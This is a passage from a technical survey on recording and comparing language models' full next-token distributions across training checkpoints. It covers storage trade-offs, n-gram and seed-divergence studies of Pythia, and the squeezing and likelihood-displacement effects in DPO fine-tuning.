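If researchers have the checkpoints' weights, they don't need to keep the distributions. They can run every checkpoint on 100 positions at a time, add the results to the matrix and delete the 2 gigabytes of outputs, but they must load each checkpoint 100 times. The finished matrix also contains no information about particular tokens, so they must run the checkpoints again to find out which tokens caused a turn in the path.

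Mao and colleagues instead had few classes but many checkpoints. Their matrix had about 23 billion entries, or 92 gigabytes at four bytes each, so they used software that reads large arrays from disk in parts. They found that distances based on 500 training images gave much the same map as all 50,000, but small samples of test images worked less well.

The structure of a language model allows another saving. In the notation of *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026), the logits are

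z = Ug + b,

where g is a short list of numbers from the model's last layer, and U and b are fixed for a given checkpoint. If g has 1,000 entries, storing it at every position takes 4 gigabytes for the whole run. Together with U and b, which are part of the saved weights, it reproduces the full distributions apart from rounding.

### Top tokens or random samples

Researchers can also store only part of each distribution. The best evidence on how to do this comes from distillation, where a student model learns from a larger teacher's predictions. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) estimate that storing Llama 3's full distributions for a trillion tokens would take 128 petabytes. They compare keeping the most likely tokens with sampling tokens according to their probabilities.

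| Stored at each position | Student's loss | Angle from the full training signal |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher predictions | 2.81 | not reported |
| Top 12 tokens | 2.87 | 58° |
| Top 50 tokens | 2.80 | 48° |
| Top 300 tokens | 2.76 | 30° |
| About 12 different sampled tokens | 2.75 | 4° |
| Full distribution | 2.75 | 0° |

The last column gives the angle between the gradient each method produces and the gradient from full distributions. The student did worse with only the top 12 tokens than with no teacher.

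Suppose the teacher's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Keeping the top two and rescaling them gives 0.625 and 0.375. The absolute errors add up to 0.4, the smallest total possible with two tokens. But averaging over more positions does not correct these errors, because likely tokens always get too much probability and unlikely ones always get none. As *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) points out, the fact that a few tokens often hold most of the probability does not by itself show that dropping the rest is harmless.

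Random sampling has no such bias. Anshumann and colleagues drew 50 times from each distribution, which produced about 12 different tokens, and used each token's share of the draws as its probability. For a token with a probability of 0.1, this estimate is correct on average, with a standard error of 0.04. Each stored token takes three bytes, so the 200 checkpoints would need about 72 megabytes, compared with 300 megabytes for the top 50 tokens.

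A sampling method that works for distillation may not work for comparing checkpoints, because noise that cancels out in training adds to distances. If two checkpoints both predict probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, separate samples of 50 will still differ, with an expected squared distance of 0.026. Moving 0.11 of probability from one token to another would produce about the same squared distance. For ordinary PCA, researchers can estimate this excess from the counts and subtract it. The correction is harder for Bhattacharyya distances because they involve square roots and logarithms.

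Keeping only the top tokens adds no random noise, but it hides changes among the unlikely ones. The top tokens may also differ between checkpoints, so a token can seem to vanish when it has only fallen from 50th place to 51st. It is better to keep the same tokens at every checkpoint and combine the probability of all the others into one outcome. Merging outcomes never increases KL or Bhattacharyya distances, so the distance computed this way is a lower bound on the distance between the full distributions.

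*Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (2026) removes the remaining bias for KL divergence. The method draws one token from the first model. If that token is outside the kept set, the method adds

log(p/q) − log(p_tail/q_tail),

where p and q are the two models' probabilities for the token, and p_tail and q_tail are their totals for all the tokens outside the set. On average, this correction recovers the full KL divergence. However, it needs both models' probabilities for the same sampled token.

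That requirement suggests a simple design for checkpoint studies. At each position, researchers could draw 12 tokens once, from the average distribution of several checkpoints, and record the exact probabilities of those same tokens throughout training. If q is the distribution they draw from, the average of

(√pᵢ − √p′ᵢ)² / qᵢ

over the sampled tokens i is an unbiased estimate of the squared Hellinger distance, and it is exactly zero when two checkpoints agree. At two bytes per probability, this takes about 48 megabytes for the whole run. Recording the loss amounts to recording one such token per position, drawn from the text instead of from a model.

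## Full next-token distributions during pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict ordinary text. Researchers have used full next-token distributions from this stage to compare checkpoints with a known reference, such as a table of how often one token follows another, and to measure the distance between two runs that differ only in random seed. Only some of these results would have been as clear from losses on the same text.

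### The bigram score

A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens. Hoogland and colleagues counted the bigrams in their small language model's training data, which gave q(j|i), the share of the time that token j follows token i. At a position where the current token is i, the bigram score is

−Σⱼ q(j|i) log pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the probability the model gives to token j at that position. This is a cross-entropy with the bigram table as the target instead of the text's actual next token. It equals the table's entropy plus KL(q‖p), so it is lowest when the model predicts from the current token alone.

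The average score over 5,000 positions reached its minimum around step 900 of 50,000, only 0.3 nats above the table's entropy. This was the end of stage LM1, where essential dynamics had shown no form. The score then rose, although the test loss fell another 2.1 nats by the end of training.

Suppose, for example, that "York" and "Zealand" each follow "New" half the time. A model that ignores the text before "New" gives each word a probability of 0.5, so its loss and its bigram score are both 0.69 nats. Later in training, the model uses that text to predict the next word, giving the right word a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Its loss falls to 0.11, but its bigram score rises to 1.20 because the score still weights both words equally.

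Losses on the actual next tokens kept falling, so they would not have shown the minimum. One extra loss per position would have been enough to show it. Researchers could draw a token from the bigram table at each position, record the loss on that token at every checkpoint, and average these losses to estimate the score. If the losses had a standard deviation of 3 nats, 5,000 of them would give a standard error of about 0.04 nats. Much of that error would cancel when comparing checkpoints, since the drawn tokens stay the same.

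As with copying by induction heads, researchers have to suspect that the model is learning bigrams before they can test for it. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in the first version of their paper.

### Distance from n-gram models

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, using Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They were testing the hypothesis that networks learn the simplest statistics of their data first. For images, these are averages and correlations between pixels. They proved that the equivalent statistics for text are the frequencies of n-grams, which are combinations of n tokens.

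An n-gram model predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it, using counts from a text corpus. A unigram model uses only the overall frequency of each token, and a bigram model also uses the preceding token. The researchers built such models from the Pile, Pythia's English training text. They generated sequences of 2,049 tokens from each model and recorded Pythia's loss on them throughout training. Subtracting the n-gram model's entropy from this loss gives the KL divergence between the n-gram model and Pythia. The entropy was 2.89 bits per byte for the unigram model and 2.04 for the bigram model.

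The loss on both kinds of text fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,024 and then fell again. The low point came earlier on unigram text. Pythia processes about 2.1 million tokens per step, so the low points came after roughly 130 to 540 million tokens. Hoogland and colleagues' model reached its lowest bigram score after only about 92 million tokens, but it had taken more steps by then.

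The second fall probably happened because the models learned to recognise from a long stretch of unigram text that its tokens were unrelated, not because they went back to predicting ordinary text from token frequencies. Early in training, the largest model's loss was about the same throughout a sequence. From about step 1,000 on unigram text and after step 8,000 on bigram text, its loss declined towards the end of a sequence. In the smallest models, the loss on these sequences eventually rose again.

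The main results therefore needed only losses on text generated by the reference model. The researchers used 4,096 sequences per checkpoint, or 8.4 million predictions, for each reference. Estimating only the average loss from 10,000 independent tokens would give a standard error of about 0.03 nats, again assuming a standard deviation of 3. Many more tokens would be useful for plotting the loss at each position. Losses on ordinary text could not replace losses on the reference model's text, because they include the benefit of every kind of context.

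*Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) also uses KL divergence, but with transformers trained on strings from randomly generated n-gram models. Because the n-gram model that generated the strings is known, KL divergence directly measures how well a transformer has learned it, unlike next-symbol accuracy.

### The training data as a reference

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) bases its reference distribution on the whole context, while an n-gram model uses only a fixed amount. For any string in the training data, the empirical next-token distribution gives each token a probability equal to the share of the string's occurrences that it follows. If a string occurs ten times and "the" follows six of them, "the" gets 0.6. Matching these shares exactly would give the lowest possible training loss.

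Izzo compared them with Pythia's predictions using total variation, ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. The comparison used about 84,000 strings, chosen to cover a range of lengths and frequencies. The distance was at most 0.0056 for a fifth of the strings, but a long tail had large distances. Agreement generally improved with model size and training. Surprisingly, the models did poorly on some strings that were frequent in the training data when many different tokens could follow them.

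Some of the strings were only one token long, and for these the reference is the bigram table itself. The larger models' predictions moved moderately closer to it throughout training. This suggests that a model whose bigram score rises on ordinary text may still use bigrams when it has no other context.

A single loss is often enough to calculate the total variation distance between the model's next-token distribution and the reference. A string of 20 or more tokens usually occurs only once in the training data, so the reference assigns probability 1 to the token that followed it. The distance is then 1 − pₜ, where pₜ is the model's probability for that token, which can be calculated from the loss. Izzo estimates that at most about 1% of randomly chosen training positions would be exceptions. But for strings that occur once, a small distance shows that the model has memorised the text, not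 that it predicts well.

For strings with several continuations, the distance also depends only on tokens that followed them, because it equals the sum of qᵢ − pᵢ over tokens where the model's probability pᵢ is below qᵢ. Losses on all the observed continuations would therefore give the exact distance. A rare string might need two or three losses, but a common word might need thousands, and keeping the full distribution is then easier.

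### The same stages in surprisal curves

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, had already found a progression through n-grams using losses on real text. They trained five 124-million-parameter models from different seeds, saved 222 checkpoints of each and recorded surprisal (per-token loss in bits) on a million tokens. The models' surprisals correlated most strongly with those of a unigram model around step 1,000. The correlations with 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models then peaked in that order.

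Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, repeated this analysis with 1,418 checkpoints, including some from two non-transformer architectures. They used only the log-probabilities of 77,999 words that actually occurred. As training continued, the correlation with longer n-grams rose while the correlation with shorter ones fell, and this drop was greater in larger models. They note that this agrees with the KL divergences that Belrose and colleagues calculated between Pythia's predictions and those of unigram and bigram models.

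A loss vector can show the order in which models come to resemble different n-gram models. The vector doesn't need to be large, because with 5,000 independent tokens, a correlation of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.003.

However, correlation doesn't measure how close two sets of predictions are. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* gives two examples. Two untrained models both give every token nearly the same probability, but the small differences are random, so their surprisals are almost uncorrelated. Two unigram models that differ only in how sharply they favour common tokens have almost perfectly correlated surprisals. For instance, suppose one model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the other gives them the squares of these values, rescaled to sum to 1, which are about 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01. The correlation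 between their surprisals is exactly 1, but the KL divergence is 0.13 nats.

The correlation causes this problem, not the losses. Half the average squared difference between the losses would be close to zero for the untrained models. For the two unigram models, it would be 0.19 nats if the tokens were sampled from the first model, which is too high but clearly above zero.

Chang and colleagues also looked at text that the models generated, which gives a rough idea of the full distribution without storing it. At step 100, 99.8% of the generated tokens were "the", a comma or a full stop. By step 1,000, 86.5% of the completions contained the phrase "of the first". The sampling settings favoured likely tokens, so these percentages exaggerate how repetitive the predictions were. But unlike surprisal curves, the generated text shows which tokens the models gave high probability, including wrong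 ones.

### Fifty runs with different seeds

Random seeds had very little effect on the n-gram curves of Belrose and colleagues. But two runs can be equally far from a bigram model and still make different predictions, so researchers need to compare the runs directly to see whether they match.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides data for studying full next-token distributions during pretraining. The release adds nine runs with new seeds for each of five Pythia models, which have 14 million to 410 million parameters. Together with the originals, this makes 50 runs, each with 154 checkpoints saved at step 0, at each power of two up to 512, and every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. A new seed changes both the initial weights and how documents are combined into training sequences, so comparing these runs cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

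*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel) compared five seeds of each model size. It measured the KL divergence between the seeds' next-token distributions at 4,662 positions in the Pile's validation set, averaged over positions and pairs of seeds, and found four phases in training.

| Steps | Training tokens | Divergence between seeds | What the models predict |
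|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | up to 34 million | almost constant | nearly equal probabilities for all tokens |
| 16 to 256 | 34 to 540 million | falls sharply | increasingly, overall token frequencies |
| 256 to 2,000 | 0.5 to 4.2 billion | rises sharply | increasingly, tokens that suit the context |
| 2,000 onwards | from 4.2 billion | falls slowly in larger models | better use of distant context |

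The average loss fell throughout, including the phase in which runs with different seeds diverged. After step 2,000, the runs converged again faster in larger models. Runs of the smallest models hardly converged at all and ended about as far apart as they had started.

The last phase began when in-context learning was improving. The researchers measured this by comparing the model's loss on a text's 500th token when given the previous 400 tokens with its loss when given only the previous 50. Unlike the score of Olsson and colleagues, this compares predictions of the same token. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may stabilise training, but their evidence is that the two changes happened at about the same time, and they did not test individual heads.

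The learning rate is another possible explanation. Kishino and colleagues, who estimated distances between seeds from log-likelihood vectors, note that Pythia's learning rate rose until step 1,430, shortly before the last phase began. Fehlauer and colleagues mention that this could have affected the phases. Belrose and colleagues trained two small Pythia models with the learning rate rising for ten times as many steps, and this did not consistently change the shape of their n-gram loss curves. Nobody has reported the same test for the divergence between seeds.

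Van der Wal and colleagues found loss spikes in seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, and seed 3 is one of the five seeds Fehlauer and colleagues included. Seed 3 appears in four of the ten pairs for that size. If it ended unusually far from the others, the remaining seeds agree more than the published average suggests, which would strengthen the finding about larger models.

### How losses fall while predictions move apart

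Two models can both get closer to the data while getting further from each other. In this invented example, four tokens can follow a context, and two models trained with different seeds start by giving them equal probabilities. Both models then learn that A is the most likely token, but make different mistakes about B and C.

| Distribution | A | B | C | D | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
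| True probabilities | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Both seeds, earlier | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| First seed, later | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.08 |
| Second seed, later | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.08 |

Each seed's expected loss falls by 0.31 nats, while the KL divergence between the two seeds' output distributions rises from 0 to 0.45. This is most likely to happen early in training, because both models make the same errors when they predict from token frequencies, and their errors can diverge as they start to use context.

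Falling losses do limit how far apart the two models' distributions can be. If KL₁ and KL₂ are the divergences of the true distribution from the two models, the straight-line distance between the square roots of the models' probabilities is at most √KL₁ + √KL₂. In the example, this limit falls from 1.34 to 0.74, while the actual distance rises from 0 to 0.46. If both losses continued to approach the entropy, the two distributions would have to converge. The losses of the smallest Pythia models apparently never get close enough to the entropy for this to happen.

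A per-token loss vector would show the separation. Where B comes next, the two seeds' losses are 1.20 and 3.00. Half the squared difference in loss, averaged over all the tokens that might follow, gives an estimated divergence of 0.32 nats, compared with the true value of 0.45. The estimate is too low because the two predictions are no longer close, but it still rises from zero.

Estimating divergence from losses requires more positions than computing it from full distributions. In the example, stored distributions give the exact divergence at a single position, whereas one loss per model gives an estimate of either 0 or 1.61 nats. If all positions were like the example, the standard error would be 0.06 nats with 100 positions and 0.01 with the 4,662 that Fehlauer and colleagues used. That many losses would be enough to detect a sharp rise, and would take about 9 megabytes for all the checkpoints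 in the study, compared with about 220 gigabytes for the full distributions at two bytes per number.

The losses in Chang and colleagues' study had already shown something similar. The correlation between their five runs was highest when the models resembled a unigram model, fell to a low point as they approached the 5-gram stage, and then rose for most of the remaining training. The dip looked minor because the correlation stayed above 0.95 from step 1,000 onwards, but the KL divergence showed that the disagreement was substantial.

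### Rare and common tokens

After step 256, the seeds' predictions remained fairly similar where the next token in the text was common, but diverged sharply where it was rare, ending further apart than at the start of training. Predictions also differed more before nouns, verbs and adjectives than before function words such as "the" and "of". By the end of training, the seeds generally agreed more before verbs than before nouns. Agreement was best on tokens that the final model predicted almost perfectly, but above a loss of about 1 bit, it was not much worse for harder tokens.

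Ordinary losses could not reliably reproduce these comparisons, however many positions researchers used. In the four-token example, the divergence between the seeds is 0.45 nats at every position, but the loss-based estimate is 0 where the next token is A and 1.61 where it is B or C. Grouping positions by their next token would therefore make the seeds appear to agree before common tokens and disagree before rarer ones, even though neither seed's prediction changes from one position to the next.

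This may affect Chang and colleagues' finding that surprisal curves varied less between runs for common tokens, with frequency explaining about 20% of the variation. The KL result supports the general conclusion, but the method could account for part of the effect in the surprisals. The two studies also disagree about function words, which tended to vary between runs once Chang and colleagues controlled for frequency and n-gram probability. Different controls or different measures could explain this disagreement.

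Grouping positions by the previous token would avoid the problem, because the next tokens would still vary within each group. Fehlauer and colleagues also grouped positions this way. Small groups would still be a difficulty for a loss vector, since a rare type of context might occur only a few dozen times among 4,662 positions.

### Agreement on answers

Fehlauer and colleagues found broadly similar phases on BLiMP, a test made of pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They rescaled the probabilities of the two sentences in each pair to add up to one, then calculated the KL divergence between seeds. Because there are only two outcomes, the total losses on both sentences are enough to calculate this divergence exactly, without stored distributions, but the loss on the grammatical sentence alone is not.

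Van der Wal and colleagues measured whether different seeds chose the same answers to multiple-choice questions. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On two science benchmarks, kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Over the same period, the larger models' predictions of ordinary text slowly became more similar across seeds, without a matching rise in agreement on answers. Researchers would need the loss on every answer option to obtain this result from losses.

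### Errors that runs share

Izzo used the PolyPythias to ask how much of a model's distance from its training data is due to chance. On average, two runs of the 70-million-parameter model were further from each other than from the data, while runs of the two larger models were closer to each other than to the data. Larger models' remaining errors are therefore more alike across runs, and retraining with a new seed would remove fewer of them.

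The four-token example resembles the smallest model. The total variation is 0.25 between the two seeds, but 0.20 between each seed and the true probabilities. Averaging the seeds' predictions gives 0.60, 0.175, 0.175 and 0.05. The total variation between this average and the true probabilities is 0.15, because the seeds' errors on B and C partly cancel.

Researchers can measure this cancellation from loss vectors, without stored distributions. At each position, they can convert the two runs' losses back into probabilities for the correct token, average them and take the negative logarithm of the average. In the example, the expected loss falls from 1.08 to 1.01 nats, which removes about half of the excess over the entropy. With 4,662 such positions, the standard error of the improvement would be only about 0.002 nats. If two runs made the same errors, averaging their predictions would not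 improve the loss.

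## Probability moving among wrong answers

On ordinary text, a token that is wrong at one position is often the right answer at another, so losses from many positions can together recover much of what each one leaves out. They recover less when an image has a single label that may be wrong, when training lowers the probability of one particular answer, or when a test compares the right answer with three specific wrong ones. In these cases, the most important change may be in the probabilities of answers that the recorded loss doesn't measure.

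### A mislabelled example in a triangle

Ren, Guo and Sutherland (2022), in *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths*, followed individual training examples to see what a classifier predicts for them before it learns their labels. They began with artificial data, for which they could calculate the true probabilities. Each of three classes had a centre μₖ in 30 dimensions, and each example was one of these centres plus random noise of size s. The classes overlapped, so a given input x could have come from any of them, with probabilities

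p*(k) = exp(−‖x − μₖ‖²/(2s²)) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − μⱼ‖²/(2s²)).

The network saw only the class that each example had actually come from, which was sometimes not the most probable one.

Three probabilities that sum to one correspond to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one class. For easy examples, the network's prediction moved quickly to the label's corner. For a hard example, whose label was far from the true probabilities, the prediction first moved towards those probabilities and then turned towards the label. The researchers call this a zig-zag path.

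The invented numbers below show such a path for an example that most probably belongs to class A but has the label B.

| Moment | A | B (the label) | C | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| Midway | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.61 |
| End | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The loss rises and then falls, which shows that the prediction moved away from B and came back. It doesn't show how the remaining probability was split between A and C, because 0.05 for A and 0.75 for C would give the same loss midway. In the triangle, moving parallel to the side between A and C doesn't change the loss.

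With more classes, the loss on a mislabeled image may not show the detour toward the true class. Suppose a ten-class network first gives every class a probability of 0.10, and later gives the true class 0.80 and the wrong label 0.10. The loss, computed against the wrong label, is 2.30 both times, even though the network now favors the true class.

Ren and colleagues attribute the turn to two competing influences. Updates on similar examples move the prediction towards the labels those examples usually have, which tend to match the true probabilities, while updates on the example itself move it towards its own label. Early in training, the network fits hardly anything, so both kinds of update are large, and the similar examples have more influence because there are many of them. Once the network fits those examples, their updates shrink, and the example's own label has more influence.

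To test this on photographs, the researchers gave random wrong labels to 1,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and tracked how often the network's top prediction for these images was the original class. This share started at about 10%, as expected from guessing, had reached about 70% when validation accuracy was best, and fell to zero by the end of training. Losses on the wrong labels would have shown when the network memorised them, but not that it had earlier classified most of these images correctly.

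In this experiment, a second loss on each image would have given the probability of the original class. With an ordinary dataset, nobody knows which labels are wrong or what the correct labels are, so researchers would need the losses on all ten classes, which together give the full distribution.

The path of a single photograph was also very noisy. For a hard image, the raw predictions were scattered over almost the whole triangle, and the zig-zag appeared only in their moving average. The averaged predictions also recovered more than 80% of the original classes. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) plots learning paths for two more datasets, one of images in 100 classes and one of news articles.

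To measure detours across a whole dataset, the 2022 study adds up each class's probability over training for each image. The image's score is the largest total among the classes other than its label. Images with wrong labels had much higher scores than average. The losses on the label only loosely limit this score. If the label's probabilities over 200 epochs (passes through the data) add up to 100, the other nine classes share the remaining 100. The score could be anything from about 11, if they share it equally, to 100, if one class has it all.

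The wrong-class probabilities were also useful for training. Ren and colleagues trained new networks to imitate the moving averages instead of the labels. On CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy from 78.1% to 80.1%, compared with 78.8% for imitating a network stopped at its best validation accuracy. When 20% of the labels in another image dataset were wrong, accuracy rose from 30.5% to 40.8%. Losses on the given labels would not have been enough to construct these training targets.

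### How one update changes other predictions

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, extend this account to language models. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. They ask how one update on a training example u changes the log-probabilities of every possible answer to another example o. For a small learning rate η,

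change in log-probabilities at o ≈ −η A K G.

- G is the model's prediction at u minus the label. It sets the direction and size of the update.
- K measures how strongly an update on u moves the logits at o. It is large when the model treats the two examples as similar.
- A subtracts the average change in the logits at o, weighted by the model's probabilities there, because the probabilities must still sum to one.

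Suppose a digit classifier trains on an image of a 4, to which it gives probabilities of 0.6 for "4", 0.3 for "9" and 0.1 for "1". Then −G is (0.4, −0.3, −0.1). If we treat K as a single number, with ηK = 0.5, the logits for a second image change by (0.20, −0.15, −0.05). If this image is a 9 with probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the average logit change, weighted by these probabilities, is −0.07. Subtracting it gives changes in log-probability of 0.27 for "4", −0.08 for "9" and 0.02 for "1". Learning the 4 has made the model slightly worse at recognising this 9. The probability of "1" has risen because its logit fell by less than the average.

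For a language model, the researchers apply the same formula at each token of a response and add up the influence of all the tokens in the training response. They assume that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable during training. They checked this directly on handwritten digits, but calculating K for language models takes too much compute, so they used a lower bound on its size instead.

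To see these influences in practice, they fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts from each of two datasets of human preferences. Their probe set had 500 of the prompts, each with up to 14 kinds of response, including the preferred and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, answers to other questions, and scrambled words. They recorded the log-probability of each response every 25 updates.

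Recording losses on chosen wrong answers as well as the right one can be enough to reveal an unwanted change. When the models trained only on preferred responses, the right answer to one training question also became more likely as an answer to a different question. The loss on the correct response fell throughout, so it did not reveal this shift. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the shift contributes to hallucination, where a model states false information as fact.

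### The squeezing effect

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to train a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. For each response, let r be its current log-probability minus its log-probability under a fixed reference model, usually the model at the start of DPO. The loss is

−log σ(β(r_preferred − r_rejected)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) and β is a constant. Only the difference between the two counts. With β = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69. It falls to 0.02 if the preferred response gains 20 nats and the rejected one loses 20, but also if they lose 20 and 60 nats. As *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out, training can reduce this loss whatever happens to the probability of the preferred response.

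In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, the preferred and rejected responses both eventually became less likely, and the probability of the rejected one fell faster. Every other response they tracked also became less likely, including the rephrasings and the answers to other questions, so the lost probability must have moved to responses they did not track.

They explain the loss of probability by what happens when training pushes down an answer that is already unlikely. In a softmax classifier where only the last layer changes, pushing down label y with strength c changes the logits as follows:

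zᵢ rises by c pᵢ for every other label i, and z_y falls by c(1 − p_y).

The logit of every other label rises in proportion to that label's current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most. The table shows one such step, with c = 2, for an invented prediction over four tokens.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| After pushing down token 4 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.037 | 0.00004 |
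| After pushing down token 1 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.150 | 0.001 |

Token 4 could lose at most 0.001 of probability, so nearly all of the 0.17 that token 1 gained came from tokens 2 and 3, which the update had not targeted. This is called the squeezing effect. Ren and Sutherland prove that, in this classifier, the most likely label other than the one pushed down always gains probability, and they show that the rest all lose it when the distribution is peaked enough. Pushing down token 1 instead spreads its probability over tokens 2 and 3.

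If token 3 were preferred and token 4 rejected, token 3's loss would rise from 2.31 to 3.30 and token 4's from 6.91 to 10.09. Those losses would be the same if tokens 1 and 2 swapped their final probabilities. For whole responses, the two losses cover even less of the distribution. Before fine-tuning, the preferred responses had an average log-probability of about −130, or a probability below 10⁻⁵⁶. Nearly all the probability was already on other responses, and the pair's losses cannot show which of those gained more.

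To find the missing probability, the researchers summed the log-probabilities of the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred response. This sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. The increase had not shown up in the 14 kinds of response on the list because none of them consisted of the model's own top choices. These top tokens may not form a sensible response when read together, since the model predicts each one from the preferred response's earlier words rather than from the other top tokens.

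The sum shows that the predictions became more concentrated, but not which tokens gained probability, because the top token can differ between checkpoints. Recording two numbers per position, the top token's ID and its probability, would show which tokens did. Neither number is available from the losses on the two responses.

The theory predicts less squeezing if the rejected response is more likely to begin with. Ren and Sutherland therefore trained Qwen1.5-1.8B on both the preferred and rejected responses before applying DPO. The probability of the top tokens then rose less, and other responses lost probability more slowly. Two AI judges compared the new model's answers with those of a model prepared in the usual way. Before DPO, both judges preferred the new model's answers 47% of the time. After four epochs of DPO, the figures were 69% and 60%. This suggests that the concentration of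 probability had been harming the answers, although the extra training could also have helped in other ways.

### "No" over "Never"

The squeezing effect is only part of the explanation. When the preferred and rejected tokens follow the same context, the upward push on one cancels most of the side effects of the downward push on the other. Only the logits of those two tokens then change directly, and the preferred token should gain probability. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation and expect squeezing to matter where the contexts differ, which happens after the first word that differs between the two responses.

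Yet preferred answers lose probability even when the contexts are identical. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one preferred and one rejected response, each one token long. They use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred response's probability. The table gives the largest falls during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

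| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |

The preferred token's probability falls most in the first row, but this is harmless because the answer still means the same thing. In the last row, training a model to say "No" made it more likely to say "Yes". The loss on the preferred token rises sharply in both cases, so they can be told apart only by the probabilities of other tokens.

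Razin and colleagues trace the problem to the vectors from which a model computes its logits. A token's logit is the inner product of its vector with a vector h that represents the context. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves h in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Suppose the vectors are (−2, 1) for "No", (−3, 0) for "Never" and (2, 0) for "Yes". The difference is (1, 1). Moving h by that amount lowers the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 3, but raises that of "Yes" by 2. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" becomes more likely relative to both.

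The same problem can undo safety training. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on a safety benchmark from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) gives a general condition for such falls. Let s₊ and s₋ be the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses' log-probabilities. In DPO the two have equal weight, so the log-probabilities change at rates proportional to

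‖s₊‖² − s₊·s₋ for the preferred response, and s₊·s₋ − ‖s₋‖² for the rejected one.

If the squared lengths are 4 and 9 and the inner product is 5, the rates are −1 for the preferred response and −4 for the other, so both become less likely while the gap between them widens. The preferred response becomes less likely whenever the inner product exceeds ‖s₊‖², which is more likely to happen when the two responses are similar. Razin and colleagues use a score of the same form, with sums of context vectors in place of gradients, to find the training pairs that cause the most displacement. Removing those pairs did more to prevent the fall in refusals than adding a term to the loss that rewards the preferred response directly.

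### Later evidence on falling likelihoods

Losses on individual tokens can at least show where in a response the probability falls. According to *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), a significant part of the fall comes from a few tokens whose probabilities collapse. The total loss on the response would not show this.

Other studies show that the preferred response does not always end up less likely than it began. In the model of images and text studied in *ACPO* (2026), the preferred response's reward (its r multiplied by β) rose briefly and then declined to about +2, while the rejected response's reward fell to −25. Because the preferred response's reward was still positive, the response was more likely than under the reference model, and comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed the decline.

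*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) adds a term to DPO that keeps the preferred response's probability from falling. The preferred response's reward stayed between −0.072 and +0.052, while the rejected response's reward fell to −14.2. The loss on the preferred response can therefore stay nearly constant while probabilities elsewhere change a lot. The training also damaged some of the model's abilities, but the paper does not establish whether suppressing the rejected responses caused the damage.

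A larger gap between the preferred and rejected responses doesn't necessarily mean a better result. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the downward push on responses that are already very unlikely. It notes that a method can better preserve the preferred and unrelated responses yet have a smaller gap, without making the rejected response much more likely.

Training on a model's own answers should reduce squeezing, because the model is unlikely to generate answers it gives very low probability, but it does not remove the problem. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) generates several answers to a question and reinforces the better ones. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that correct answers often gained little probability or lost some. For models that use search tools, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in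 Agent Search* (2025) derives that this is worse when the incorrect answers are improbable or resemble the correct ones. These two conditions match those behind squeezing and displacement in DPO.

### From a lower loss to a wrong choice

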